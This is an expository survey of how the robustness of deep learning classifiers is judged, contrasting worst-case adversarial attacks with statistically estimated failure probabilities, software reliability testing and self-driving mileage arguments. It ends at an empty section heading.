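# Failure Rates and Worst-Case Attacks in Judging the Robustness of Deep Learning Models

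## Two questions about a model: can it fail, and how often does it fail?

A deep learning model is robust if it keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change slightly. The model computes its answers from a large set of numerical parameters, which are adjusted during training to fit example data. Nobody can tell from those parameters how the model will handle a new input, so engineers test it. One kind of test searches for a small change that makes the model fail, which shows whether failure is possible. This test is used mainly in security research, where an opponent picks the input. Another kind, used in reliability engineering, where inputs vary by chance, draws changes at random from a stated probability distribution and counts the failures to estimate how often the model fails.

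Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers, and the definitions are easiest to state there.

### Classifiers, norm balls and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel. It computes a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "dog" and "truck", and returns the label with the highest score. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten labels, has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. The image is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a slightly altered copy is a nearby point.

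A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input. Its shape depends on the distance measure. Under the maximum norm, $L_\infty$, the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value, so a ball of radius $\gamma$ is a cube containing every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most $\gamma$. Under the Euclidean norm, $L_2$, the ball is round and permits either a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many. Most image files record brightness in 256 steps, so radii in this literature tend to be fractions such as 8/255.

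An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made one from a photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They moved every number in the image up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the classifier GoogLeNet changed its label. They chose each direction using the gradient, the rate at which the model's error rises as that number rises, and moved the number whichever way increased the error.

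### The largest loss within the ball

That procedure is a simple worst-case attack: a search for the change, within an allowed set, that does most damage to the model's answer. "Damage" here means loss, a number that stays small while the model favours the correct label and grows as it favours wrong ones. Let $x$ be an input with correct label $y$, $S$ the set of allowed changes (usually a norm ball), and $L$ the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$. The quantity an attack looks for, in the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, is

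$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

Real attacks approximate this maximum, which an ideal attack would find every time. Projected gradient descent, the attack used by Mądry and colleagues, takes many small steps in directions that increase the loss and puts the image back inside the ball whenever a step leaves it. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. They noted that the experiment could not rule out isolated points of much higher loss.

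For a yes-or-no verdict, one asks only whether any allowed change alters the answer. Writing $f(x)$ for the label that the model returns, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a function that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the adversarial robustness at one input is

$$\mathrm{AR}(x) = 1 - \max_{\delta \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta) \neq y\big].$$

A model scores 1 on an input if it withstands every allowed change to that input, and 0 if even one change makes it fail. Researchers report the average score over a test set, which is the percentage of inputs on which the model withstands every change. In practice, they count the inputs on which the model withstood the attacks they tried. Since an attack can miss a change that would make the model fail, the reported percentage can be higher than the true one but never lower.

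### The failure probability and the distribution behind it

The second measure replaces the maximum with an average. Let $\omega$ be the perturbation distribution, the stated probability distribution from which a tester draws changes. The failure probability at $x$ is

$$p(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim \omega}\big[f(x+\delta) \neq y\big],$$

and probabilistic robustness is $1 - p(x)$. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, who also made the published case for this kind of measure, wrote it with a margin: the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right one. The model fails when the margin reaches zero, and $p$ is the total probability of the region where that happens. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) keeps the same margin and the same integral, and takes the complement as its measure of robustness.

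Authors define failure slightly differently. Webb and colleagues compare the model's label for the altered image with its label for the unaltered one, while others compare it with the true label. *RoMA* (2021), a method for measuring robustness around one input, ignores wrong answers if the model's confidence in them is below a chosen threshold.

A much larger difference comes from $\omega$. The model, the input and the norm ball together determine the maximum loss, but the failure probability also depends on how likely each change within the ball is. The distribution can be uniform over the ball, or bell-shaped so that small changes are more likely. The noise may also depend on the image itself, as when a camera produces more of it in dark areas.

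Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*. They tested one classifier, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, on images it labelled correctly before any change, and limited all changes to a norm ball of radius 16/255 under the maximum norm. The classifier's probabilistic robustness was 97.21% under uniform noise and 95.28% under Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. It fell to 76.29% when they trained a random generator of changes to make the classifier fail as often as possible. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of worst-case attacks, adversarial robustness was 0.00%.

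Wang and colleagues also proved that probabilistic robustness under any distribution on the ball is at least as high as adversarial robustness. Its lowest value over all such distributions, including those that put all their probability on a single change, equals adversarial robustness, because a worst-case attack corresponds to a distribution that always delivers the most damaging change.

### Two classifiers that the same attack defeats

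Suppose an input consists of two numbers, so the norm ball under the maximum norm is a square. Two classifiers both label the centre of the square correctly. The "pinhole" classifier is wrong only in one square near the left edge, with sides a thousandth as long as those of the ball. The "strip" classifier is wrong throughout the rightmost fifth of the ball.

An ideal attack finds a failing point for both classifiers, so both have an adversarial robustness of 0 at this input. Under uniform noise, the pinhole classifier fails with probability $1/1000 \times 1/1000$, or one in a million. The strip classifier fails with probability 0.2, which is 200,000 times as high.

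The order of the two failure probabilities reverses under a different distribution, in which half of all changes land inside the pinhole and the other half are spread evenly over the left four-fifths of the square. The pinhole classifier then fails about half the time, and the strip classifier never fails. The attack gives the same result as before because the set of allowed changes is the same.

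The pinhole is less contrived in higher dimensions, where a region can be wide in every direction and still fill a tiny fraction of the volume. In a ball with 20 dimensions, a failure region that spans half the allowed range of every number occupies $(1/2)^{20}$ of the volume, again about one part in a million. With the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, the fraction is about $10^{-925}$, so uniform noise will in practice never hit the region.

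### Estimating the probability by plain random sampling

Drawing the regions on paper made these probabilities easy to compute. For a real network nobody knows where the failure regions lie, and the tester has to estimate $p$. Plain random sampling, also known as standard or crude Monte Carlo, is the most direct way:

1. Draw $n$ changes independently from the perturbation distribution.
2. Run the model on each altered input.
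3. Count the failures, $k$, and report $\hat p = k/n$.

The estimate is right on average, and Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give its variance as $p(1-p)/n$. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root of that:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or the shape of the failure region. Beck and Zuev consider this the method's main strength, because the accuracy for a given $p$ and $n$ is the same however irregular the region is. The tester only needs to be able to run the model, and doesn't need access to its parameters or gradients.

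The weakness shows when $p$ is small. An error of 0.001 is negligible if $p$ is 0.2 and useless if $p$ is one in a million, so for rare events the sensible yardstick is the standard error divided by $p$ itself. To bring this relative error down to $r$, the tester needs

$$n = \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2} \approx \frac{1}{p\,r^2} \quad \text{for small } p.$$

Estimating the failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes 400 tests for the strip classifier under uniform noise and about 100 million for the pinhole classifier. The expected number of failures in these tests, $np$, is close to $1/r^2$, so a 10% error requires roughly 100 observed failures. The pinhole classifier needs more tests to reach that number because it fails less often.

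With far fewer tests than that, there are usually no failures. The pinhole classifier would get through 10,000 uniform draws without a failure 99 times out of 100, giving an estimated failure rate of exactly zero. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) treats such a zero as a substantial error because it is off by 100% of the true value.

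### Putting limits around the estimate

Testers show the uncertainty in an estimated failure rate with a confidence interval, a range computed from the results by a rule that, over repeated testing, captures the true value with a stated frequency, commonly 95%. The textbook rule takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with $\hat p$ standing in for the unknown $p$. This rule is unreliable when failures are rare. When $k = 0$, the computed standard error is also 0, so the interval shrinks to a single point and wrongly implies that the model never fails.

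The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by working from the binomial distribution, which gives the exact chance of each possible count of failures in $n$ independent tests. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, sets it out as follows. For a confidence level of $1-\alpha$, the upper limit $p_U$ is the failure probability at which a count as low as the observed one would have a chance of only $\alpha/2$, and the lower limit $p_L$ is the one at which a count as high as that would have a chance of only $\alpha/2$:

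$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i} = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i} = \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

Statistical software solves both equations using quantiles of the beta distribution, and *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives this form in its comparison of interval methods. For example, three failures in 10,000 tests give an estimated failure rate of 0.0003 and a 95% interval from about 0.00006 to 0.0009. Most of the interval lies above the estimate.

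Statisticians call this interval "exact" because the probability that it contains the true value of $p$ is at least the stated confidence level, whatever $p$ is. Thulin calculates that it is on average about $1/n$ longer than the main approximate intervals. The coverage of those approximate intervals can fall below the stated level for some values of $p$, so some regulators insist on exact ones.

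### The bound after a test with no failures

With $k = 0$ the arithmetic is short. The chance of $n$ tests in a row without failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants only an upper limit puts the whole 5% on one side and solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, for series of more than 30 patients, as a caution against reading a complication rate of zero as an absence of risk. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval reserves half of the 5% for the lower end, and its upper limit after a clean run is higher, about $3.7/n$.

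Bringing the one-sided bound down to 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure (29,956 by the exact formula). The table compares this with the testing needed to measure a probability of the same size.

| Failure probability $p$ | Tests for a standard error of one tenth of $p$ | Clean tests for a 95% upper bound of $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 299 |
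| 0.0001 | about 1 million | about 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | about 100 million | about 3 million |

Bounding a small probability takes far fewer tests than measuring it, but the number needed rises if the model fails any of them. One failure in 30,000 tests raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the tester would need about 47,000 tests with only that one failure to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. A model's true failure probability must also be well below the target for the model to pass regularly. If it is 1 in 20,000, half the target, the model gets through 30,000 tests without a failure only about 22% of the time.

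The 95% describes the testing procedure. If $p$ were 1 in 10,000, a clean run of 30,000 tests would happen about one time in twenty. This does not mean that $p$ has a 95% chance of lying below the bound. Beck and Zuev describe a Bayesian version that does permit that reading, in which the tester treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before testing. After $n$ clean tests, $p$ then has a 95% chance of lying below $1 - 0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, which is practically the same bound when $n$ is large.

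Both readings assume that the tests are independent draws from the stated distribution, and neither rules out adversarial examples. The pinhole classifier is built to have one, yet it would pass all 30,000 tests drawn uniformly at random about 97% of the time.

### One input and all the inputs in use

Everything so far concerns the surroundings of a single input. A user of a classifier wants to know something wider: how often it will be wrong on the inputs that actually arrive. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, define this overall unreliability as the probability of misclassification per input,

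$$\lambda = \int \mathbf{1}[x \text{ causes a misclassification}]\; \mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx,$$

where $\mathrm{Op}$ is the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that a system will meet in use. The integral runs over every possible input, where the local failure probability covers one small ball.

A model can have perfect local robustness and still be unreliable. Zhao and colleagues describe a classifier that labels every image "dogs". Changing an image never changes the label, so the classifier is completely robust if robustness only requires a constant label, but it is wrong about every cat. Local results therefore bear on reliability only when the tester compares the model's outputs with the true labels.

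A model's failure probability around one input is a poor guide to its failure probability around another. A road-sign classifier might have a local failure probability of one in a million around daylight images and 0.2 around night images. If one image in a hundred is from the night, the average is about 0.002. If half are, the average is 0.1, even though the model hasn't changed. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, calls one minus the average failure probability "total statistical robustness" when success means that the label stays the same.

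Ordinary test accuracy gives an estimate of the overall failure rate. Zhao and colleagues point out that it amounts to plain random sampling from the operational profile, provided that the test set represents that profile. They add that developers often collect equal amounts of training data per category, whatever the proportions in use. The same sample-size arithmetic applies here. If a model correctly labelled 30,000 images drawn independently from the inputs in use, that result would bound $\lambda$ below 1 in 10,000, while the same result on 30,000 altered copies of one photograph would bound only the failure probability around that photograph.

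Dong, Huang and colleagues add a third level above these two, the whole system that contains the classifier, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). A vehicle with a second sensor may avoid an accident even when the classifier misreads a sign, so the vehicle's accident rate is a different quantity from the classifier's $\lambda$.

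## What software reliability testing had established by 2016

Long before deep learning, engineers had to put limits on very small failure probabilities for the software that flies aircraft and shuts down nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that such software doesn't wear out and its faults are there from the start. Its failures look random only because its inputs arrive at random. The same is true of a trained image classifier, so much of the older work applies to it.

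### Failures per hour and failures on demand

Flight-control software runs continuously, so engineers describe its reliability by a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when another part of the plant becomes unsafe. For systems like this, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when it is needed.

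The probability of failure on demand is a failure probability like those in the previous section, with each demand as one trial. A failure rate can be converted into one. If a program handles $K$ inputs an hour and fails on each with probability $p$, its failure rate is $pK$ per hour, and its chance of failing at least once in $t$ hours is

$$P(t) = 1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-pKt}.$$

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a program that handles ten inputs a second and may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its failure probability per input can be at most $2.78 \times 10^{-15}$. Systems that are used rarely can meet a safety target with a much higher failure probability per use. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, a shutdown system that fails on one demand in 10,000 will fail when needed about once in 10,000 years.

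The best-known requirement of this period was fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour for civil airliners. It formally excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought this exemption unreasonable wherever engineers quantify other risks. They also rejected the criticism that the figure is too small to be meaningful. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it amounts to about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

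### Testing in proportion to use

A program's failure rate depends on how it is used. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. John Musa of AT&T Bell Labs developed the operational profile to describe a system's use, and *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993) sets out a systematic way to determine one. In its original form, the profile lists the system's operations and the probability of each. Musa (1999) gives the example of a call-forwarding product where 18% of operations are answered voice calls without a pager, 17% are unanswered ones and 15% are fax calls.

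If operation $i$ makes up a share $\pi_i$ of all use and the program fails on a fraction $f_i$ of its runs, the failure probability per operation in use is

$$p = \sum_i \pi_i f_i.$$

This sum over operations is the counterpart of $\lambda$ in the previous section. A tester can estimate it by plain random sampling, drawing operations in these proportions and typical inputs within each.

Tests meant to find bugs run operations in different proportions from those in actual use. Suppose the call-forwarding program fails on one fax call in 1,000 and on half of all audits of its phone-number database. Audits are one operation in a million, and everything else works. The program's failure probability in use is then about 0.00015, nearly all of it from fax calls. A tester who suspects the audit code might spend half the tests on audits and half on fax calls, and would see about 25% of them fail.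 Fixing the audit fault would remove almost every failure from the test results but lower the failure probability in use by about a third of one per cent.

The bug hunter's work was still useful because the fault was real, but the 25% figure depends as much on which cases the tester chose as on the program. Reweighting the results could correct for this skew if the probability of choosing each test were known, but tests picked by judgement have no such probabilities. Dong and colleagues therefore treat "assessment testing" and "debug testing" as distinct activities.

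The number of bugs found is also a poor guide to reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A team could remove hundreds of these faults without users noticing a difference.

### A billion hours of operation

Testing from the operational profile gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but a lower target rate requires more testing. A system with a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour fails on average once in $10^9$ hours, which is about 114,000 years of running a single copy. To meet the zero-failure bound from the previous section, that copy would have to run about three times as long without failing.

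Testing several copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure in proportion to the number of copies. Butler and Finelli's target of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour flight is ten times stricter than $10^{-9}$ per hour. They calculated that ten copies would take 114,155 years to show one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. They doubted that anyone could afford more than ten copies of such an expensive system.

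A single failure would also be weak evidence. Butler and Finelli considered a test meant to distinguish a system that meets their target from one that fails ten times as often. If the test stops at the first failure and has a 5% chance of rejecting the good system, it has a more than 50% chance of accepting the bad one. Waiting for three failures reduces that chance to between 1% and 2%, but takes an expected 342 years with 10,000 copies under test.

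They found that a slow system can be tested much faster than it runs in service. A program that receives one input a day in service, and can process a test input in a tenth of a second, would be expected to fail after 1.32 years of continuous testing. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. The tester also has to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program.

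Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which the assessor starts with a "prior", a probability distribution that expresses belief about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. They began from ignorance, with every failure rate equally plausible, much as Beck and Zuev do. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is then

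$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Its chance of running another billion hours without failing is about one in a million.

A stronger prior raises these odds, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior rather than the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor wants an even chance that the program will run for a million hours without failing, and has time to test it for 1,000. Under one prior that gives this result, the chance is 45.8% before the test begins, and a thousand hours without failure raises it by about four percentage points.

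### Where else confidence might come from

Both pairs of authors therefore looked for evidence that could justify a strong belief before testing.

Reliability growth models estimate how reliable a program is after debugging. Engineers repair the fault behind each failure, and the models extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures. The gains shrink because the faults that cause the most frequent failures are repaired first. Littlewood and Strigini show this for a command and control system, whose total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure by the 40th failure and 70 times by the 130th. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth curve to six experimental programs and extended it to their target. The last bug that had to be fixed to reach that target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program. A repair can also introduce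 a new fault, and only another long run without failures can rule that out.

A second hope was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version fails on one run in a million and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in $10^{12}$ runs. At one run per second, that is a failure rate of roughly $10^{-8}$ per hour, and a laboratory could feasibly test each version. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

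If software versions do not fail independently, testers have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which brings back the original problem. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. An analyst who took this as proof of independence would estimate the system's failure rate at about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, which is about 300 times too low.

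A developer's past success gives only limited assurance about the next product. Littlewood and Strigini treat each past project as a trial that either met its reliability target or missed it. If nothing is known beforehand about the developer's success rate, the probability of another success after $n$ successes in $n$ projects is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target, and the calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

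Mathematical proof can in principle establish more, since a correct proof covers every input. But people and proof tools make mistakes, and a proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. Littlewood and Strigini expected mistakes to become less of a problem as techniques improved, but they expected the risk of an inaccurate description to remain. They thought combining the different kinds of evidence would support somewhat stronger claims, though still far short of $10^{-9}$.

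Regulators responded in different ways. The guidance for aircraft software relied on good development practice and set no numerical target for software errors, on the ground that no available method gave trustworthy figures. Under British nuclear guidelines, designers were never to assume a probability of failure on demand below $10^{-4}$ for safety-critical software, which pushed them towards separate backup systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

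Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argued that the limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect about it. They rejected a common reading of the 1993 argument, that nobody can ever demonstrate anything better than $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$. Cheaper computing had already moved the limit by allowing very long tests on emulators. After enough simulated testing, they wrote, the larger doubt is whether the test equipment and the "oracle" that judges each answer right or wrong are reliable.

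### Self-driving cars and 275 million miles

By the mid-2010s, self-driving cars had raised the question of how much testing is enough for machine learning systems. Google had driven its self-driving fleet about 1.3 million miles and presented the record to Congress. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough to demonstrate safety.

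Their benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial, they used the zero-failure bound to find the number of clean miles $n$ required:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Google's whole record covered less than half a per cent of it. The test amounts to showing that the cars cause no deaths over a distance in which human drivers would cause about three.

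A demonstration of safety takes the fewest miles when no deaths occur during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars must drive to measure their death rate to within 20%, which takes about 96 deaths, and how far to show that they are 20% safer than human drivers. The table gives the miles needed for all three at 95% confidence. The mileage in the last row also gives a fleet that really is 20% safer an 80% chance of passing the test.

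| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A determined company could drive enough test miles to establish a crash rate, but not a death rate. A hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles required for death rates. If the true improvement were 5%, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

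The figure depends on what counts as a failure. Driverless Future, a commentator's website, argued that the calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and obtained 291 million miles. The objection is sound because deaths in the same car are not independent events, but it changes the figure by only about 6%.

Three assumptions matter more. The first is that miles are independent trials. In the extreme case where miles came in blocks of 100 that always succeeded or failed together, 275 million miles would contain only 2.75 million independent trials, and the bound on the failure probability would be 100 times weaker.

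The second assumption is that the car stays the same. Developers update the software throughout testing, and strictly speaking, each update restarts the count. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a fatal crash would force a redesign, which could make the earlier data obsolete. They suggest that a constant rate may still serve as a first approximation if the car's overall reliability is determined by a simple safety system that the updates don't affect.

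The third assumption is that test miles follow the cars' operational profile. A clean record on dry suburban roads bounds the death rate only on such roads. The human benchmark also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything known about a car before it goes on the road. Zhao and colleagues responded with conservative Bayesian inference, a method engineers had already used for systems such as nuclear protection software. The method addresses a weakness in ordinary Bayesian analysis, which requires a complete prior distribution. Assessors can rarely justify one, and when the data contain few or no failures, the shape they choose can decide the result.

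The method requires much less of the assessor. Before road testing, the assessor states a goal $g$ for the failure probability per mile and a confidence $q$ that the car meets it. Zhao and colleagues add a lower limit on the failure probability of any vehicle, because tyres and engines also fail. Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence, after the test, that the failure probability is below $b$, the bound the assessor wants to support.

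Zhao and colleagues proved that this worst prior puts all its weight on two values. After a clean run, one is the goal itself, the worst value that still counts as meeting it, and the other lies just above $b$, where a car is unacceptable but hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The confidence after $n$ clean miles is then

$$C = \frac{q(1-g)^n}{q(1-g)^n+(1-q)(1-b)^n},$$

and solving for $n$ gives, for small probabilities,

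$$n \approx \frac{1}{b-g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}\right).$$

In their main example, $b$ is the human death rate and the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, and would take the same hundred cars a little over three years. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence needs 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's figure.

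The formula shows where the saving comes from. Ninety per cent confidence means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to roughly double the odds. At even prior odds the method asks for 273 million miles, almost exactly the classical number. An assessor who was already 95% confident of the goal would need no road testing at all. (The two kinds of 95% differ in meaning, as the previous section explained, so the comparison of miles is a loose one.)

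The method therefore helps those who can justify a strong prior. The prior in the example is bold, because it requires 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human before the road test that is meant to show it is merely as safe. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the evidence could come from simulation, or from verifying a simple backup system that stops the car and uses no machine learning. Older assurance methods work best on this kind of component, but it still has to detect when to act, and Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about process records and proofs apply to it too. No amount of failure-free driving can support a bound stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

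Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to a new version of a car, or the same car in a new environment, using partial knowledge of how the old and new failure rates are related. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lets the assessor account for doubt about whether successive miles are independent.

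The quality of the records also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that monitors a self-driving car and decides whether to intervene. This software can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that if the log records failures but not their kind, even an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

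## Image classifiers under attack and under random noise, 2013 to 2019

Three years before Kalra and Paddock published their count of test miles, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described failures of image classifiers that random testing would almost never find. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named these failures adversarial examples.

Many of their experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, each with 784 grey pixels of brightness between 0 and 1. For each image, they searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that would make a classifier mislabel it. These changes were typically about 0.06 per pixel, and accuracy on the changed images was 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large, made the digits hard for a person to read, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right.

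The changes also caused errors in networks they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two differently built networks on one half of the data and a third on the other half. They then scaled up changes made for the first network to 0.1 per pixel. The second network mislabelled 98% of the resulting images and the third 43%. Random noise of the same size caused errors on fewer than 3%.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets near almost every image, much as rational numbers lie among the real numbers, so random sampling hardly ever hits one. They said they did not understand how often such pockets occur. Goodfellow and colleagues soon proposed instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Even without such pockets, a linear classifier shows the same gap between the effects of chosen and random changes.

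### Why a random change has to be so much larger

A linear classifier with two labels computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and picks the label according to its sign. The boundary between the labels, where the sum is zero, is flat. The shortest change that reaches it runs straight towards it, along the direction of the weights $w$, and has length

$$r = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

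Now suppose the change runs along a random line through the image. Only movement along $w$ brings the image closer to the boundary. If the line makes an angle $\theta$ with $w$, a change of length $t$ covers only $t\,|\cos\theta|$ of the distance, so reaching the boundary takes

$$t = \frac{r}{|\cos\theta|}.$$

The typical size of $\cos\theta$ follows from symmetry. Choose coordinates so that the first axis points along $w$, and describe the random direction by a vector of length 1. Its first coordinate is then $\cos\theta$. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$. A typical $|\cos\theta|$ is therefore about $1/\sqrt d$, which gives

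$$t \approx \sqrt d \; r.$$

A random change is nearly parallel to the boundary. The factor $\sqrt d$ is 28 for an MNIST digit, 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph in three colours. The ratio of 16 that Szegedy and colleagues saw on MNIST is of the same order as 28, though the comparison is rough because their classifiers had ten labels.

### Curved boundaries and other kinds of noise

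Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the argument needs an extra condition. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measured curvature by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point, so a sharper bend means a smaller ball. They proved that the $\sqrt d$ relation still holds, up to constant factors and with high probability, if the boundary is flat enough. The condition becomes stricter as $d$ grows, because a random change must be much larger than a chosen one to reach the boundary and is therefore more likely to meet a bend.

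They also studied an attacker who can choose the most damaging change only within a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space. This attacker needs a change $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the best unrestricted one. If $m$ is a hundredth of $d$, the change needs to be only ten times as long, whereas a purely random change on ImageNet would need to be about 388 times as long.

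Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four combinations of network and dataset, using 1,000 images for each. For subspaces with a quarter to a hundredth of the dimensions, the measured length averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. The tests did not come close to the purely random case, where $m$ is 1. The researchers also could not measure the curvature in full, so they drew two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked almost straight.

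Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) tested purely random noise more directly in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. They defined the tolerable noise as the size at which the label changes with a stated probability, 1.5% in their main experiments. They fitted one constant to a linear MNIST classifier and reused it to predict the tolerable noise for VGG-19, a deep network, on 200 ImageNet images. The predictions were close for every type of uniform noise they tried. They also used the theory to predict, correctly, that most photographs would keep their label when stored with only three bits per value, even though this visibly degrades them.

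The $\sqrt d$ factor can disappear when the noise is related to what the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier looks at a single pixel, and the norm ball is a cube under the maximum norm. Both an attacker and random noise only have to move that one pixel, so the attacker gains almost nothing by choosing the direction. Franceschi and colleagues also found a case where the ratio was higher than predicted. They added noise only to nearly white pixels in 30,000 photographs and expected a ratio between half and twice $\sqrt d$, but VGG-19 tolerated more noise than the upper limit in photographs with many white pixels. They suspected that this happened because white pixels often belong to the background, so noise on them doesn't point in a typical direction relative to the boundary.

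### From a failure rate to the nearest error

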